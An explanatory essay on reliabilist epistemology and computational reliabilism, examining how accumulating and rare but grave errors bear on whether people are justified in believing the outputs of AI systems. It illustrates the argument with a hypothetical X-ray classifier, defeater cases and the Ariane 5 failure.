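# How accumulating prediction errors affect a system's reliability and the justification of its outputs

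## Reliabilism, computational processes and the worry about accruing errors

Reliabilism is the theory in epistemology that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable source, one that mostly leads to the truth. Some philosophers of science now apply it to computers, under the name computational reliabilism, to explain when people may accept the output of a simulation, an algorithm or an AI system that they cannot inspect step by step. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, accept that such systems are sometimes wrong, but add that the errors accrue and eventually make the process unreliable. They make this point in two sentences of a paper about whether people and AI systems predict better together than apart. They do not explain how the errors add up or when a person should stop believing the system.

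### Process reliabilism

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave reliabilism its standard form in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). His version, process reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if the process that formed it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. For example, someone who looks at a nearby tree in daylight and believes that a tree is there has a justified belief, because eyesight is mostly right in those conditions. A belief about the number of coins in a jar that comes from guessing is unjustified even if it is correct, because such guesses are mostly wrong.

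Goldman reached reliabilism by sorting examples of how people form beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning give justified beliefs, while wishful thinking, hunches and hasty generalisation do not, and the two groups seem to differ in how often their processes go wrong. Degrees of justification also match degrees of reliability. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing it is a goat than someone who glimpses it from far off, and distant glimpses mislead more often. But these examples do not settle whether reliability is what justifies a belief. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, a survey broadly sympathetic to reliabilism, Beddor (2026) points out that Goldman's good processes also tend to yield beliefs that the evidence supports, so a rival theory based on evidence fits the same examples.

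In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an AI system to check 1,000 X-rays a week for fractures. At launch, the system reads 95% of them correctly, and the hospital requires its accuracy to stay at or above 90%.

Reading X-rays with this model is a process type, a kind of process that can be repeated. A process token is one run of it, such as reading one patient's wrist X-ray. Each token gives either a right or a wrong answer, so only the type can be right 95% of the time. This is why Goldman attributed reliability to types.

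But every token belongs to many types, and the reliability figure depends on which type is chosen. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The standard illustration, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), is a man named Smith who sees a maple tree through the window on a sunny afternoon. The process that produced his belief could be classed as perception, as vision, or as looking at maple trees in sunshine. In the hospital example, suppose that 900 of the weekly X-rays show adults and 100 show children, and that the system is right on 864 of the adults and 86 of the children. It is then right on 950 out of 1,000 overall, the advertised 95%, but its accuracy is 96% for adults and 86% for children, which is below the hospital's line. Whether a doctor is justified in believing the system about a child's wrist depends on which type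 the reading is assigned to, and Goldman had no exact rule for choosing. Similarly, Ferrario and colleagues ask developers to report performance by subgroup because a good overall result can hide a failure in one group.

The 95% is a truth ratio, the share of a process's outputs that are true, or adequate for their purpose, over a stated set of outputs. If the system gives *n* readings and *c* of them are correct, its truth ratio is *c*/*n*, here 950/1,000. One has to state the set because the ratio may differ between one week, a whole year and the test images used before launch. A propensity is how often the process would be right across the cases it is meant for, whether or not they occur. If the system is weak on hairline fractures of the hip, that weakness lowers its propensity even in a month when no patient comes in with one, but it doesn't affect that month's truth ratio. Goldman left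 open whether reliability is a truth ratio or a propensity, since people ordinarily assume that the two are close, but the choice affects what it can mean for errors to accrue.

The reliability threshold is the lowest truth ratio or propensity at which a process still justifies belief. No one has fixed its value in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can be below 1.0 but must be above .50, and presumably well above. Goldman accepted this vagueness because the everyday notion of justification is just as vague, and Beddor compares it to the word "expensive", for which no one expects an exact price. A hospital, however, needs an exact threshold and has to choose one. Its choice of 90% leaves the system a margin at launch, when it makes 50 wrong readings a week and the limit is 100.

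### Belief without a view of the inside

Process reliabilism requires the process that produces a belief to be reliable, but the believer does not have to know that it is reliable or be able to say why. Goldman gives the example of someone who has long forgotten the evidence for a belief. If the evidence was good and memory has preserved the belief, it is still justified, even though the person could not defend it.

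Beddor takes Descartes as the model for an older tradition that ties justification to what a thinker can find by reflection. Reflection alone cannot show whether a process is reliable. Eyesight is reliable in this world but would be unreliable in a world full of mirages, even though a person there might feel just as sure of what they saw. Epistemologists call reliabilism externalist because what justifies a belief can be something the believer has no access to.

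Reliabilism appeals to people who work with opaque systems because it does not require them to check every step of a process. Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the elements of it that bear on its result. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two ways this can happen. The person may have no access to the steps, because the machine generates and discards them too fast, or may have access but not enough time to check them all. Someone who understands the hardware can follow a program that prints "hello world", but no one, however diligent, can do the same for most programs in computational science. If justification required checking every step, scientists would not be justified in believing their own simulations.

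Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, discuss the practical case of KIARA, a research project on robots that help emergency services with hazards such as radioactive bombs. The robots run on components from possibly hundreds of developers, and a police officer who steers one through a suspected bomb laboratory cannot check that work. On Goldman's account, the officer's beliefs can still be justified, because justification depends on whether beliefs formed in this way are mostly true.

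### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek gave the first full statement of computational reliabilism. They apply Goldman's principle to computer simulations, so that a person's belief about a simulation's results is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation. They also borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. A good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more probable that the next cup will be good, whereas a good one from a bad machine was luck.

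Durán and Formanek depart from Goldman on one point by also requiring reasons to think the simulation is reliable. Without this requirement, the theory would not explain why researchers spend much of their working time showing that their methods are reliable. The reasons can come from four sources. Verification and validation check the program against the underlying mathematics and its results against measurements. Robustness analysis looks for results that several different models share. The other two sources are the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Schmidt and Blatt call the resulting view a hybrid. Reliability justifies the results, as in Goldman, but a responsible user must also be able to argue that the simulation is reliable.

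*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory from simulations to algorithms in general, focusing mainly on machine learning. A person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. An algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. The paper replaces the four sources with three types of reliability indicator, which are tests, methods or practices that give reason to think a process is reliable.

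Technical performance covers how people build, test and maintain the system. For example, developers can validate an algorithm that forecasts the course of a disease by comparing its forecasts with the clinical records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease.

Indicators of scientific practice concern the knowledge that goes into a system, and Durán's most telling example is a system built without such knowledge. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. The network scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the first result was not due to overfitting. Durán still denies that the network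 could justify anyone in believing that a given person is a criminal. Criminality depends on law and social circumstance, and the network's design took neither into account.

Social scrutiny includes debate, replication and trials. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a team used BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers, to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment. Other researchers objected that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would be especially dangerous for patients with poor immunity. The team accepted that this restricted the drug's use, and work on it continued. The dispute helped settle which errors the field would tolerate and for which patients the output was valid.

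The face-reading network is an awkward case for the theory. If "reliable" just means "mostly right", a network that separates the photographs so well looks reliable, and the verdict against it needs another basis. Probably the best reply is that the network was mostly right about the labels on a set of photographs, but judging whether someone is a criminal is a different task, and nobody knows the network's truth ratio for that task. On this reading, the indicators are evidence about reliability rather than an alternative to it, although Durán writes more loosely of indicators that confer reliability.

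Schmidt and Blatt object that computational reliabilism sets no threshold for reliability. They think the threshold should rise with the moral stakes, so that a medical system has to be right more often than one whose mistakes do little harm. They also object that people, not algorithms, form the beliefs. When a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may take the door as certain, while an engineer who knows the system's limits will hesitate. The same output is then part of an unreliable belief-forming process for the novice and a reliable one for the engineer. Ferrario and colleagues partly answer this second objection by treating a person and an AI system working under a fixed protocol as a single process with its own reliability. The hospital's 95% is a figure for the AI system alone, and doctors using it would do better than that if they overruled it wisely and worse if they misread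 its confidence scores.

### The remark about accruing errors

After the definitions and the list of indicators, Ferrario and colleagues discuss error in two sentences. They write that computational reliabilism justifies belief in the predictions of a reliable process, but that these predictions can occasionally be imprecise, inadequate for a specific purpose or simply wrong. The hospital's system might mark a break two centimetres from its true place, correctly report a fracture to a surgeon who needs to know whether the bone has shifted, or miss the fracture altogether. Ferrario and colleagues add that the accrual of such errors over time would affect the process's propensity to give adequate predictions, "ultimately making it unreliable". They then return to the indicators without giving a mechanism, a rate or an example.

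Durán had made the point before, but in wordings that differ in meaning. In *Beyond transparency*, the propensity shifts if failures "perpetuate over time". *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) says that the theory tolerates ordinary errors as long as their frequency does not shift the algorithm's reliability. Errors that accrue grow in number, while errors that perpetuate themselves persist, perhaps at the same level as before. Frequency is a rate, so it can stay constant even as the number of errors grows.

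Goldman and the computational reliabilists agree that occasional error is tolerable. But each of the 50 X-rays misread every week belongs to a patient, and Humphreys has objected that a single error can be serious enough to discredit a system even if it barely changes the system's truth ratio.

A system's total number of errors can grow while its truth ratio stays the same. At a constant truth ratio of 95%, the hospital's system makes 50 errors in its first week and 2,600 by the end of its first year. If a growing total were enough to make a process unreliable, every fallible process, including eyesight, would become unreliable just by running for long enough. So the remark needs a stronger reading. Perhaps the error rate rises, or early errors cause later ones, or people learn from the accumulated errors something that was true of the process all along. To cross the hospital's threshold,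 weekly errors would have to more than double, from 50 to over 100, and the passage mentions nothing that would cause this.

A process's measured reliability also depends on the period chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a difficulty the philosopher Matthew Frise raised in 2018. A process can be more reliable at one time than at another, as weather forecasting is more reliable now than it was twenty years ago, and reliabilists have said little about which period counts. Suppose the X-ray system has a truth ratio of 95% for the first 48 weeks of the year and 88% for the last four. Its ratio for the whole year is about 94.5%, comfortably above the threshold, even though it was below the threshold for those last four weeks. The annual figure is a poor guide to how reliable the system is for a patient who comes in during the last week.

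It is also unclear who would notice a drop in reliability. Ferrario and colleagues count monitoring, incident reports and audits among the social indicators, partly in answer to the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, who has stressed how hard it is to diagnose an opaque system's failures from outside. They also observe that measuring accuracy requires ground truth, the right answer against which a prediction is scored, and that users don't have it when they decide. Doctors who already knew which bones were broken would not need the system. The theory's externalism, which makes it attractive, is a drawback here, because a doctor whose justification rests on the system's reliability, and on nothing the doctor can see, can lose that justification without any sign of it. When the system slips from 91% to 89%, the screen looks the same and the validation report from launch is still on file.

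## Whether a process that sometimes errs can justify belief

Reliabilists tolerate occasional errors because they set the reliability threshold for justification below 100%. In their view, a belief is justified if the process that formed it has a truth ratio or propensity at or above that threshold, so a process that meets it can still produce some false beliefs, and these are justified too. In the hospital, a doctor who believes one of the week's 50 wrong readings is just as justified as a doctor who believes one of the 950 right ones, because the same process produced both.

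The argument depends on counting right and wrong readings as products of the same process type. Goldman noticed that a type can be so narrow that it has only one instance, which makes it either completely reliable or completely unreliable. "Reading this wrist, in this image, at 10:14 on Tuesday" is such a type. If all types were that narrow, every wrong reading would come from a process with a truth ratio of zero, and no false belief could be justified. The argument therefore assumes fairly broad types, and how broad they should be is an open question known as the generality problem.

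The first premise allows either a truth ratio or a propensity, and the choice matters most when a process is new. Comesaña, in *What Lottery Problem for Reliabilism?*, objects to using the actual truth ratio, because chance can give a good process a low ratio, or a bad one a high ratio, when people have used it only a few times. Suppose the hospital has run its system on only ten X-rays. Even with a propensity of 95% and independent errors, the chance of at least two wrong readings is about 9%, and two would bring the truth ratio down to 80%. It would be odd if that bad luck made the readings unjustified. Using propensity avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide which merely possible cases count, because almost any process fails in strange enough conditions.

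The second premise has wide support. Comesaña points out that if a process had to produce only true beliefs, a belief would have to be true to be justified. A few philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, nevertheless hold that only knowledge is justified, which rules out justified false beliefs. On their view, someone who is wrong through no fault of their own is blameless but unjustified. Beddor illustrates this with a driver doing 61 miles an hour in a 60 zone, whose speedometer has just broken and shows 59. The driver has broken the limit but has a good excuse.

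Beddor objects to this view because someone whom a demon deceives with perfect illusions seems to believe as they should, since neither disbelief nor suspending judgement would be a better response to their experience. This objection is weaker in the doctor's case, because the doctor could instead be 95% confident in a reading without flatly believing it.

### How low the threshold can be

Goldman's 1979 paper left the threshold vague, but his 1986 book was slightly more definite. According to *The reliability problem for reliabilism* (Frise, 2017), Goldman wrote there that the ratio of true to false beliefs must be over 1-to-1 (more than 50% true), without specifying how far over, and two pages later that it is probably not less than 1-to-1. On the most permissive reading, a process that is right 51% of the time could justify belief.

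Requiring a process only to be right more than half the time is too lax for the hospital, even leaving aside how serious each error is. A system that was right 51% of the time would misread 490 X-rays a week, and a coin toss would answer "is there a fracture?" correctly half the time. The requirement also seems too lax as an account of justification, because a doctor who believed every reading would have to expect almost half of those beliefs to be false. The threshold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presumably "quite a lot greater" than .50, is closer to how people ordinarily judge such cases.

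A poor process may still justify something weaker than belief, such as a credence, which is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Beddor describes a 2016 proposal by the philosopher Weng Hong Tang that a credence of *x* is justified if it rests on grounds that lead to the truth in a proportion of cases close to *x*, and the person has no fuller grounds that would give a different figure. A doctor could then justifiably be 51% confident in the poor system's readings and 95% confident in the good system's. The hospital would need a threshold only for decisions, such as whether to put an arm in plaster.

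### The lottery objection

Raising the threshold still leaves some doubtful cases. Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets and one winner. Someone who believes their ticket will lose, purely because of the odds, has a 99.9999% chance of being right, which makes the belief more reliable than almost any instrument or expert. According to the objection described in *Reliabilism* (Olsson, 2016), a reliabilist should accept that this person knows the ticket will lose, but intuitively nobody can know this from statistics alone.

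Comesaña replies that this is an objection about knowledge. The ticket-holder's belief is widely considered justified. If it is also true, and not by a freak coincidence, but still isn't knowledge, then knowledge requires more than justification, truth and the absence of such a coincidence. That is a problem for anyone who defines knowledge by those three conditions, whatever their theory of justification.

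Comesaña takes a case by the philosopher Jonathan Adler more seriously, because it concerns justification itself. It is known that exactly one in every thousand of a factory's widgets is defective. One worker stamps every widget "OK" while playing a video game, and is right 999 times out of 1,000. A second worker tests each widget with a detector that is hard to use, and has a 0.003 chance of error on each, three times the first worker's rate. Yet Adler holds that only the second worker knows that a widget is sound, and that the first is not even justified in believing it outright.

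Comesaña proposes tying reliability to the evidence behind a belief. Forming the belief *p* on evidence *e* is reliable if Pr(*p*|*e*), the probability of *p* given *e*, is above some threshold *r*. This helps with Adler's case, because the two workers make different kinds of mistake. If the detector is as likely to mislead on sound widgets as on defective ones, nearly all of the careful worker's mistakes are sound widgets stamped "Defect", and only about a quarter of the "Defect" stamps are right. But only about three in every million widgets this worker stamps "OK" are defective. So when both workers believe that a widget is OK, the careful worker's belief is more probable, at 99.9997% against 99.9%. A reliabilist can therefore agree with Adler that the careful worker is better justified, but will find it harder to agree that the lazy worker isn't justified at all, since 99.9% is above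 any ordinary threshold.

The same arithmetic applies to X-rays. Suppose that 100 of the week's 1,000 X-rays show a fracture, and that the system reads 95% of these and 95% of the others correctly. It then finds 95 of the fractures and raises 45 false alarms. A reading of "fracture" is right 95 times out of 140, or 68%, while "no fracture" is right 855 times out of 860, or over 99%. The truth ratio for all readings together is still 95%, but a doctor who relies on that figure when the screen shows "fracture" overestimates the reading's reliability, which is only 68% and well below the hospital's line.

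This definition also has to specify what sort of probability it uses. Beddor discusses Comesaña's example of a trainee doctor whose patient has symptoms that only one disease can cause. The trainee has not studied and does not know this. The objective probability of the disease, given the symptoms, is very high, but the trainee would not be justified in diagnosing it. Comesaña concludes in *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?* that the probability must be evidential, which means roughly how strongly a person's evidence supports a claim. Beddor thinks this gives up one of reliabilism's main attractions, explaining justification without relying on notions of the same kind, such as evidential support.

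In *What Else Justification Could Be*, the philosopher Martin Smith rejects the idea that justification is a matter of high probability. He imagines a computer that picks its background colour at random, with a 999,999 in a million chance of blue and a one in a million chance of red. Its owner switches it on and leaves the room. Bruce, who knows nothing about the random colours, walks in and sees a blue screen. The owner's belief that the screen is blue has a 99.9999% chance of being true. Bruce's belief is less likely to be true, since he might be hallucinating or a coloured light might be shining on the screen. But if someone asks what colour the screen is, Bruce can answer "blue", whereas the owner should answer only that it is overwhelmingly likely to be blue.

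Smith explains the difference by what would have to happen for each of them to be wrong. If Bruce sees blue and the screen is red, something must have gone wrong with his eyes or the lighting. The owner could be wrong without any such fault, because the red number was as likely to come up as any other single number. Smith therefore proposes that evidence justifies a belief by giving it normic support. Evidence E gives a proposition P normic support if the most normal situation where E and P are both true is more normal than any situation where E is true and P is false. Here, a situation is less normal if it requires more explanation.

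Smith's account explains why one kind of bad process doesn't justify belief. In the week with 100 fractures, someone who reported "no fracture" for every X-ray without looking would be right on 900 out of 1,000 and would barely meet the hospital's requirement. Those reports would clearly be unjustified. On Smith's account, this is because a missed fracture would need no explanation beyond the fact that some patients have fractures.

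The case of the AI system is less clear. A doctor who believes a reading only because the system is right 95% of the time seems to be in much the same position as the owner of the computer. The reading itself has normic support only if each misreading has its own explanation, such as a blurred image or an unusual bone. Some misreadings may instead be just the share that a statistical method gets wrong.

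Normic support also has an awkward consequence when errors accumulate. Smith illustrates that "normal" need not mean "frequent" with Tim, who would normally be home by six even if roadworks make him late more often than not. By the same reasoning, the hospital system's X-ray readings would still normally be right even if a faulty scanner made most of them wrong. A doctor who didn't know about the scanner could still be justified in believing them, however many errors had accumulated. McGlynn, in *Justification as 'would-be' knowledge*, argues against Smith that justification is sufficiently high likelihood, even in lottery cases. For a hospital, likelihood is surely the better guide, because a wrong reading harms the patient whether or not it has an explanation.

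### Many outputs taken together

Even if a doctor is justified in believing each of 1,000 readings, it does not follow that anyone is justified in believing that every one of them is right. About 50 are wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 in 10²³. For just three readings, the chance that all are right is about 86%, already below the hospital's 90%, and for 14 it is below one half.

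The expected number of errors is 50 whether or not the errors are independent, but dependence changes how they are spread across weeks. In the most extreme case, the system would be right about everything in 95% of weeks and wrong about everything in the rest. If the errors were independent, a week without any would be practically impossible.

Philosophers call a version of this problem the preface paradox. An author has checked every statement in a long book and believes each of them, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes, because long books do. Both attitudes seem reasonable, yet the author's beliefs cannot all be true. A radiologist who believes each of the week's readings, and also believes that about 50 of them are wrong, is in the same position.

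Many epistemologists respond that a person can be justified in believing each of several claims without being justified in believing their conjunction. Smith shows that, if so, a person could be right to accept an argument's premises and its validity, and still be right to remain undecided about its conclusion. Comesaña points out that the puzzle arises for anyone who connects belief with a high degree of confidence, not only for reliabilists. Credences avoid the conflict, because the radiologist can be 95% confident in each reading and almost certain that at least one is wrong.

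But Goldman's version of reliabilism faces another difficulty. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if its outputs tend to be true when its inputs are true, and holds that such a process produces justified beliefs when its inputs are justified. Joining beliefs into a conjunction is always conditionally reliable, since a conjunction of truths is true. So if the belief in each of the 1,000 readings is justified, Goldman's principle implies that the belief that all 1,000 are right is justified too, although it is almost certainly false.

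Goldman acknowledged this sort of problem in a footnote about series of imperfect processes. He replied that his theory describes the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without noticing such cases, and that anyone who wants a stricter notion could strengthen the principles. A simple way would be to require the conjunction itself to be probable enough.

Totals can also mislead, even if no one believes a long conjunction. In the week with 100 fractures, the system reports 140. If a health authority used its readings to count fractures, the count would be 40% too high, even though 95% of the readings were right. The errors do not cancel out because there are nine times as many X-rays without a fracture as with one, so there are nine times as many false alarms as missed fractures. The system's truth ratio for single readings therefore does not show whether its weekly count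 is accurate.

### What learning of an error does

So far the doctor has known only the general rate of error. Once people find particular errors, those errors may be defeaters, though not all are. A defeater is something a person learns or could learn that removes the justification of a belief.

Suppose the doctor hears that the system misread another patient's ankle last week. If the doctor already knew that about 50 readings a week are wrong, this is one of the 50 and gives no new reason to doubt today's reading. In fact, if exactly 50 readings out of 1,000 were wrong, finding one would leave 49 among the other 999, so each of the others would be very slightly more likely to be right. But if the 95% was only a rough estimate, an unexpected error is some evidence that the true accuracy is lower.

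An error on a closely similar image is more worrying. Suppose the patient is a child, and the doctor hears that the system has just misread another child's wrist. One case proves little, but it may prompt the doctor to look up the figure for children, which is 86%. The system has not become less reliable, but the doctor now has reason to assign the reading to a less reliable type.

Evidence about the reading itself usually weakens the justification for the doctor's belief the most. If a radiologist examines the same X-ray and sees no break, the doctor has what epistemologists call a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the belief is false. If the doctor discovers that the image belongs to another patient, the doctor has an undercutting defeater, a reason to think the grounds for the belief have no proper connection to the truth. The patient may still have a fracture, but the reading is no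 longer evidence of one.

A rebutting defeater can cancel all the support that a system's output gives a belief. When one X-ray in ten shows a fracture, a "fracture" reading from a system that is right 95% of the time has a 68% chance of being right. If an equally accurate radiologist, whose errors are independent of the system's, sees no fracture, the probability of a fracture falls back to 10%.

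Goldman saw that reliability alone cannot account for defeat, in which a belief loses its justification because the believer has good reason to doubt it. In his example, Jones's parents falsely tell him that he had amnesia at the age of seven and later developed false memories of that time. Jones has excellent reason to trust his parents, but he goes on believing his memories, which are accurate. Goldman judges that these beliefs are unjustified, even though memory is a reliable process. One remedy would be to also require that Jones have a reliably formed belief that his memory is reliable. Goldman rejected this, partly because he thought that animals and young children could have justified beliefs without having any beliefs about where they come from.

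He added a no-defeater clause instead. A belief that comes from a reliable process is justified if the person had no other reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief had they used it too. Jones did have one, since he could have thought about what his parents told him, so his belief is unjustified even though their story is false. Similarly, a mistaken audit could remove a doctor's justification for believing the AI system's output even if the system remained just as accurate.

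Goldman had in mind only two available processes, recalling evidence that one already has and working out what it implies. He left out gathering new evidence, because a belief can be justified even if further investigation would overturn it. A doctor who has read a report of the system's failures with children, and ignores it, therefore has a defeated belief. But if the report is in a shared folder that the doctor has never opened, Goldman's clause does not apply, and failures could accumulate in the hospital's files without defeating anyone's belief.

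Beddor argues that Goldman's clause gives the wrong result in several cases. In one, Dina sees a red sculpture at an exhibition. A staff member tells her that it is a white sculpture under hidden red lights, but the curator then tells her that the staff member is thinking of a different exhibit. Dina seems justified again in believing that the sculpture is red. But trusting the staff member is still a reliable process, and it would have led her to give up the belief, so under the clause her belief is still defeated. The clause would also imply that a hospital could not restore its doctors' justification by withdrawing a mistaken audit.

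Beddor (2015) gives two other counterexamples. In one, Harry sees a tree in good light. He is also very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger, who was an extreme sceptic in 1975, would have advised anyone to believe. If Harry made the prediction, he would conclude that Unger would advise him to suspend judgement about the tree, and he admires Unger enough that he would follow the advice. Under Goldman's clause, Harry's belief is defeated, although Harry has no good reason to consult an imaginary Unger.

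Clarence's case shows the opposite error. He believes that his department will be hiring, and a reliable colleague tells him that the search is off. Clarence hates this colleague so much that he could not believe anything the colleague told him. No available process would change his mind, so his belief has no defeater under the clause, even though it is plainly unjustified. A natural fix is to restrict the clause to processes that a person *should* have used, but Beddor objects that this "should" is itself a notion about justification, which reliabilism was supposed to explain.

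Some reliabilists would say that a person who ignores a warning is using a different process. "Believing the system" may be reliable, while "believing the system despite reports that it fails on children" is not. Beddor thinks this is partly right but doubts that it works in every case, because every ignored warning would have to change the type of process, and every new type would have to be unreliable.

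Beddor prefers to combine reliabilism with the idea that justification depends on all of a person's reasons or evidence, and sketches two ways of doing so. In one, which Beddor calls Reasons Reliabilism, an experience gives someone a reason to believe something if a reliable process available to them leads from such experiences to such beliefs. Beddor then compares the reasons in rounds, a method taken from the philosopher John Pollock. Every reason counts in round 0. In each later round, a reason counts unless one that counted in the previous round defeats it.

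At the exhibition, Dina's experience of red and the staff member's testimony both drop out in round 1, because the testimony defeats the experience and the curator's correction defeats the testimony. Nothing is left to defeat the experience in round 2, so it counts again from then on and her belief is justified, which is the right result. Harry's belief is also justified, because a prediction of Unger's advice is no reason to think that there is no tree or that his eyes are misleading him.

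The other approach, Credal Reliabilism, replaces belief with credence and truth with accuracy. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 for a true claim or to 0 for a false one. Beddor draws on a result by Briggs and Pettigrew about conditionalising, the standard rule for revising credences in response to new evidence. For any plan that breaks the rule, there is a plan that follows it and is more accurate whatever the world is like. This would explain in terms of accuracy why people should not ignore defeaters. However, the result depends on adding together the accuracy of a person's credences before and after the evidence, and Beddor accepts that the guarantee no longer holds if only the later credences count.

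Credal Reliabilism suits the hospital case better than an account that only classifies beliefs as defeated or undefeated, because known errors differ in how much they should lower a doctor's confidence. An ordinary error on another patient should hardly change it. It should fall from 95% to 86% when the doctor realises that the system does worse with children, and from 68% to 10% when an equally good radiologist disagrees.

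### Declining to answer

A system can also avoid errors by not answering when it is likely to be wrong. When a language model cannot answer a factual question correctly, it may decline or guess. Its guess rate is the share of such questions on which it guesses.

The share of a model's answers that are wrong depends on both its guess rate *g* and its accuracy *a*, the proportion of all questions that it answers correctly, so a guess rate of 59%, for example, does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. The model answers *g*(1 − *a*) of all questions incorrectly, and the truth ratio of the answers it gives is *a* / (*a* + *g*(1 − *a*)). The table gives results for four hypothetical guess rates. The second and third columns assume an accuracy of 50%. The last column instead gives the accuracy at which 90% of a model's answers would be right.

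| Guess rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of answers that are wrong | Accuracy needed for 90% of answers to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 29.5 | 37% | 84% |
| 50% | 25 | 33% | 82% |
| 11% | 5.5 | 10% | 50% |
| 4% | 2 | 4% | 26% |

Two models that can answer the same share of questions can therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold. With a guess rate of 4%, a model that can answer half of the questions is right in 96% of the answers it gives, and a user has a good claim to be justified in believing them. With a guess rate of 59%, a model that can also answer half is right in only 63%. An update that makes a model guess more often could make its answers unreliable without reducing the number of questions it can answer.

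A model could achieve a perfect truth ratio by answering only the easiest questions, but it would leave the rest unanswered. Olsson notes that Goldman, in his 1986 book, assessed processes for their power as well as their reliability. Power is roughly a process's ability to answer the questions people ask it.

Suppose the hospital's system starts referring its 60 most doubtful X-rays each week to a radiologist, and that it would have misread 30 of them. It now gives 940 readings, of which 920 are right. That is 98% of the readings it gives, up from 95%, but only 92% of the X-rays it receives. If the hospital applied its 90% rule only to the readings given, the system could keep meeting the rule while referring a growing share of X-rays to the radiologist.

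## Rare but grave errors

The hospital's 90% rule counts every wrong reading equally, whether the system misses a broken toe or a broken neck. In a 2020 video talk, Paul Humphreys objected that reliabilists treat computers in the same way. He drew attention to "statistically insignificant but serious errors", which are too infrequent to change a system's truth ratio but grave in themselves. Durán reconstructs and answers this argument in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. It runs roughly as follows:

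1. The reliability of a process depends on how serious its errors are as well as how often it makes them.
2. One egregious error can show that a system does not know its subject.
3. So one such error can be enough to withdraw the verdict that a system is reliable, even if its truth ratio hardly changes.

Humphreys still thinks frequency matters. On his definition, an instrument gives a basis for knowledge only if its output comes from a process with a high proportion of accurate outputs. But he thinks a serious enough error can undermine the belief that an agent "truly knows what they are talking about". People often judge human experts this way. A geography teacher who places Brazil in Africa loses more credibility than one who misremembers the length of a river, even if each makes only one mistake.

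Humphreys gives no rule for telling grave errors from ordinary ones, and Durán assumes that the relevant community can recognise them. It is therefore unclear whether a grave error is one that does great harm or one that reveals a serious fault in the system. Suppose the hospital's system misses a hip fracture so faint that most radiologists would miss it too. The patient may suffer badly, but the error doesn't indicate an unusual fault. If the system instead reports a broken wrist on a chest X-ray, any doctor will notice and nobody will be harmed, but the hospital will wonder what the system has been responding to all along. Durán mentions a well-known image classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf, a harmless error that revealed the classifier was relying on snow in the background.

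### What one error can reveal

One error can be strong evidence of a defect even when it barely changes the truth ratio. As an illustration, suppose the hospital thinks there is a 5% chance that its system has a certain hidden defect. With the defect, the system makes one grave error per 1,000 readings on average, and without it, one per million. In its first 1,000 readings, the system makes exactly one grave error. If readings are independent, the probability of this is about 0.368 with the defect and about 0.001 without it. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the system has the defect is now

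(0.05 × 0.368) / (0.05 × 0.368 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.95.

A single error has raised the probability of the defect from 5% to about 95%, largely because a sound system would so rarely make such an error. If a sound system made one per 10,000 readings instead of one per million, the same observation would raise the probability only to about 18%.

Even if the defect certainly exists, it adds only about one error per 1,000 readings. That would lower the system's accuracy from 95% to 94.9%, still well above the hospital's threshold. A reliabilist can agree that the error is alarming evidence of a defect and still deny that the system is unreliable overall. Humphreys's conclusion follows only if severity counts in its own right or the defect makes the system much worse at some part of its job than it is overall.

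The snow classifier could have a defect of the latter kind. It might classify 99% of all animal photographs correctly but misclassify nearly every husky in snow. Someone who learned this would have reason to treat "classifying dogs in snow" as a separate process type and to stop trusting the classifier's outputs for such photographs. This explanation depends only on how often the classifier is wrong about them, so a reliabilist who thinks that severity is irrelevant to reliability can use it.

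### How rare the errors were

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. Durán treats this as a statistically insignificant error because the navigation system had worked on Ariane 4 and in all the testing for Ariane 5. But the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes the testing differently.

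Engineers had reused Ariane 4's navigation software almost unchanged on Ariane 5. One function, which served no purpose after lift-off, converted a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. The number stayed below that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, so the number became too large and the navigation computer shut down. The rocket's main computer then processed diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

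According to the Board, nobody had tested the navigation unit on Ariane 5's trajectory, and the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification. When investigators ran the software in a simulation with data from the flight, it failed in the same way. The software's good record was therefore for the process type "navigating an Ariane 4". When used for "navigating an Ariane 5", it would very likely have failed on every flight that followed the planned path, so a reliabilist can call it unreliable for that task without giving extra weight to the severity of the crash.

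Durán gives a hypothetical forensic example in which a face-recognition algorithm with an excellent record of identifying suspects picks out an innocent person. If DNA and other evidence decide the case, experts can treat the error as tolerable. It is much more serious when there is no DNA and the match is the main evidence.

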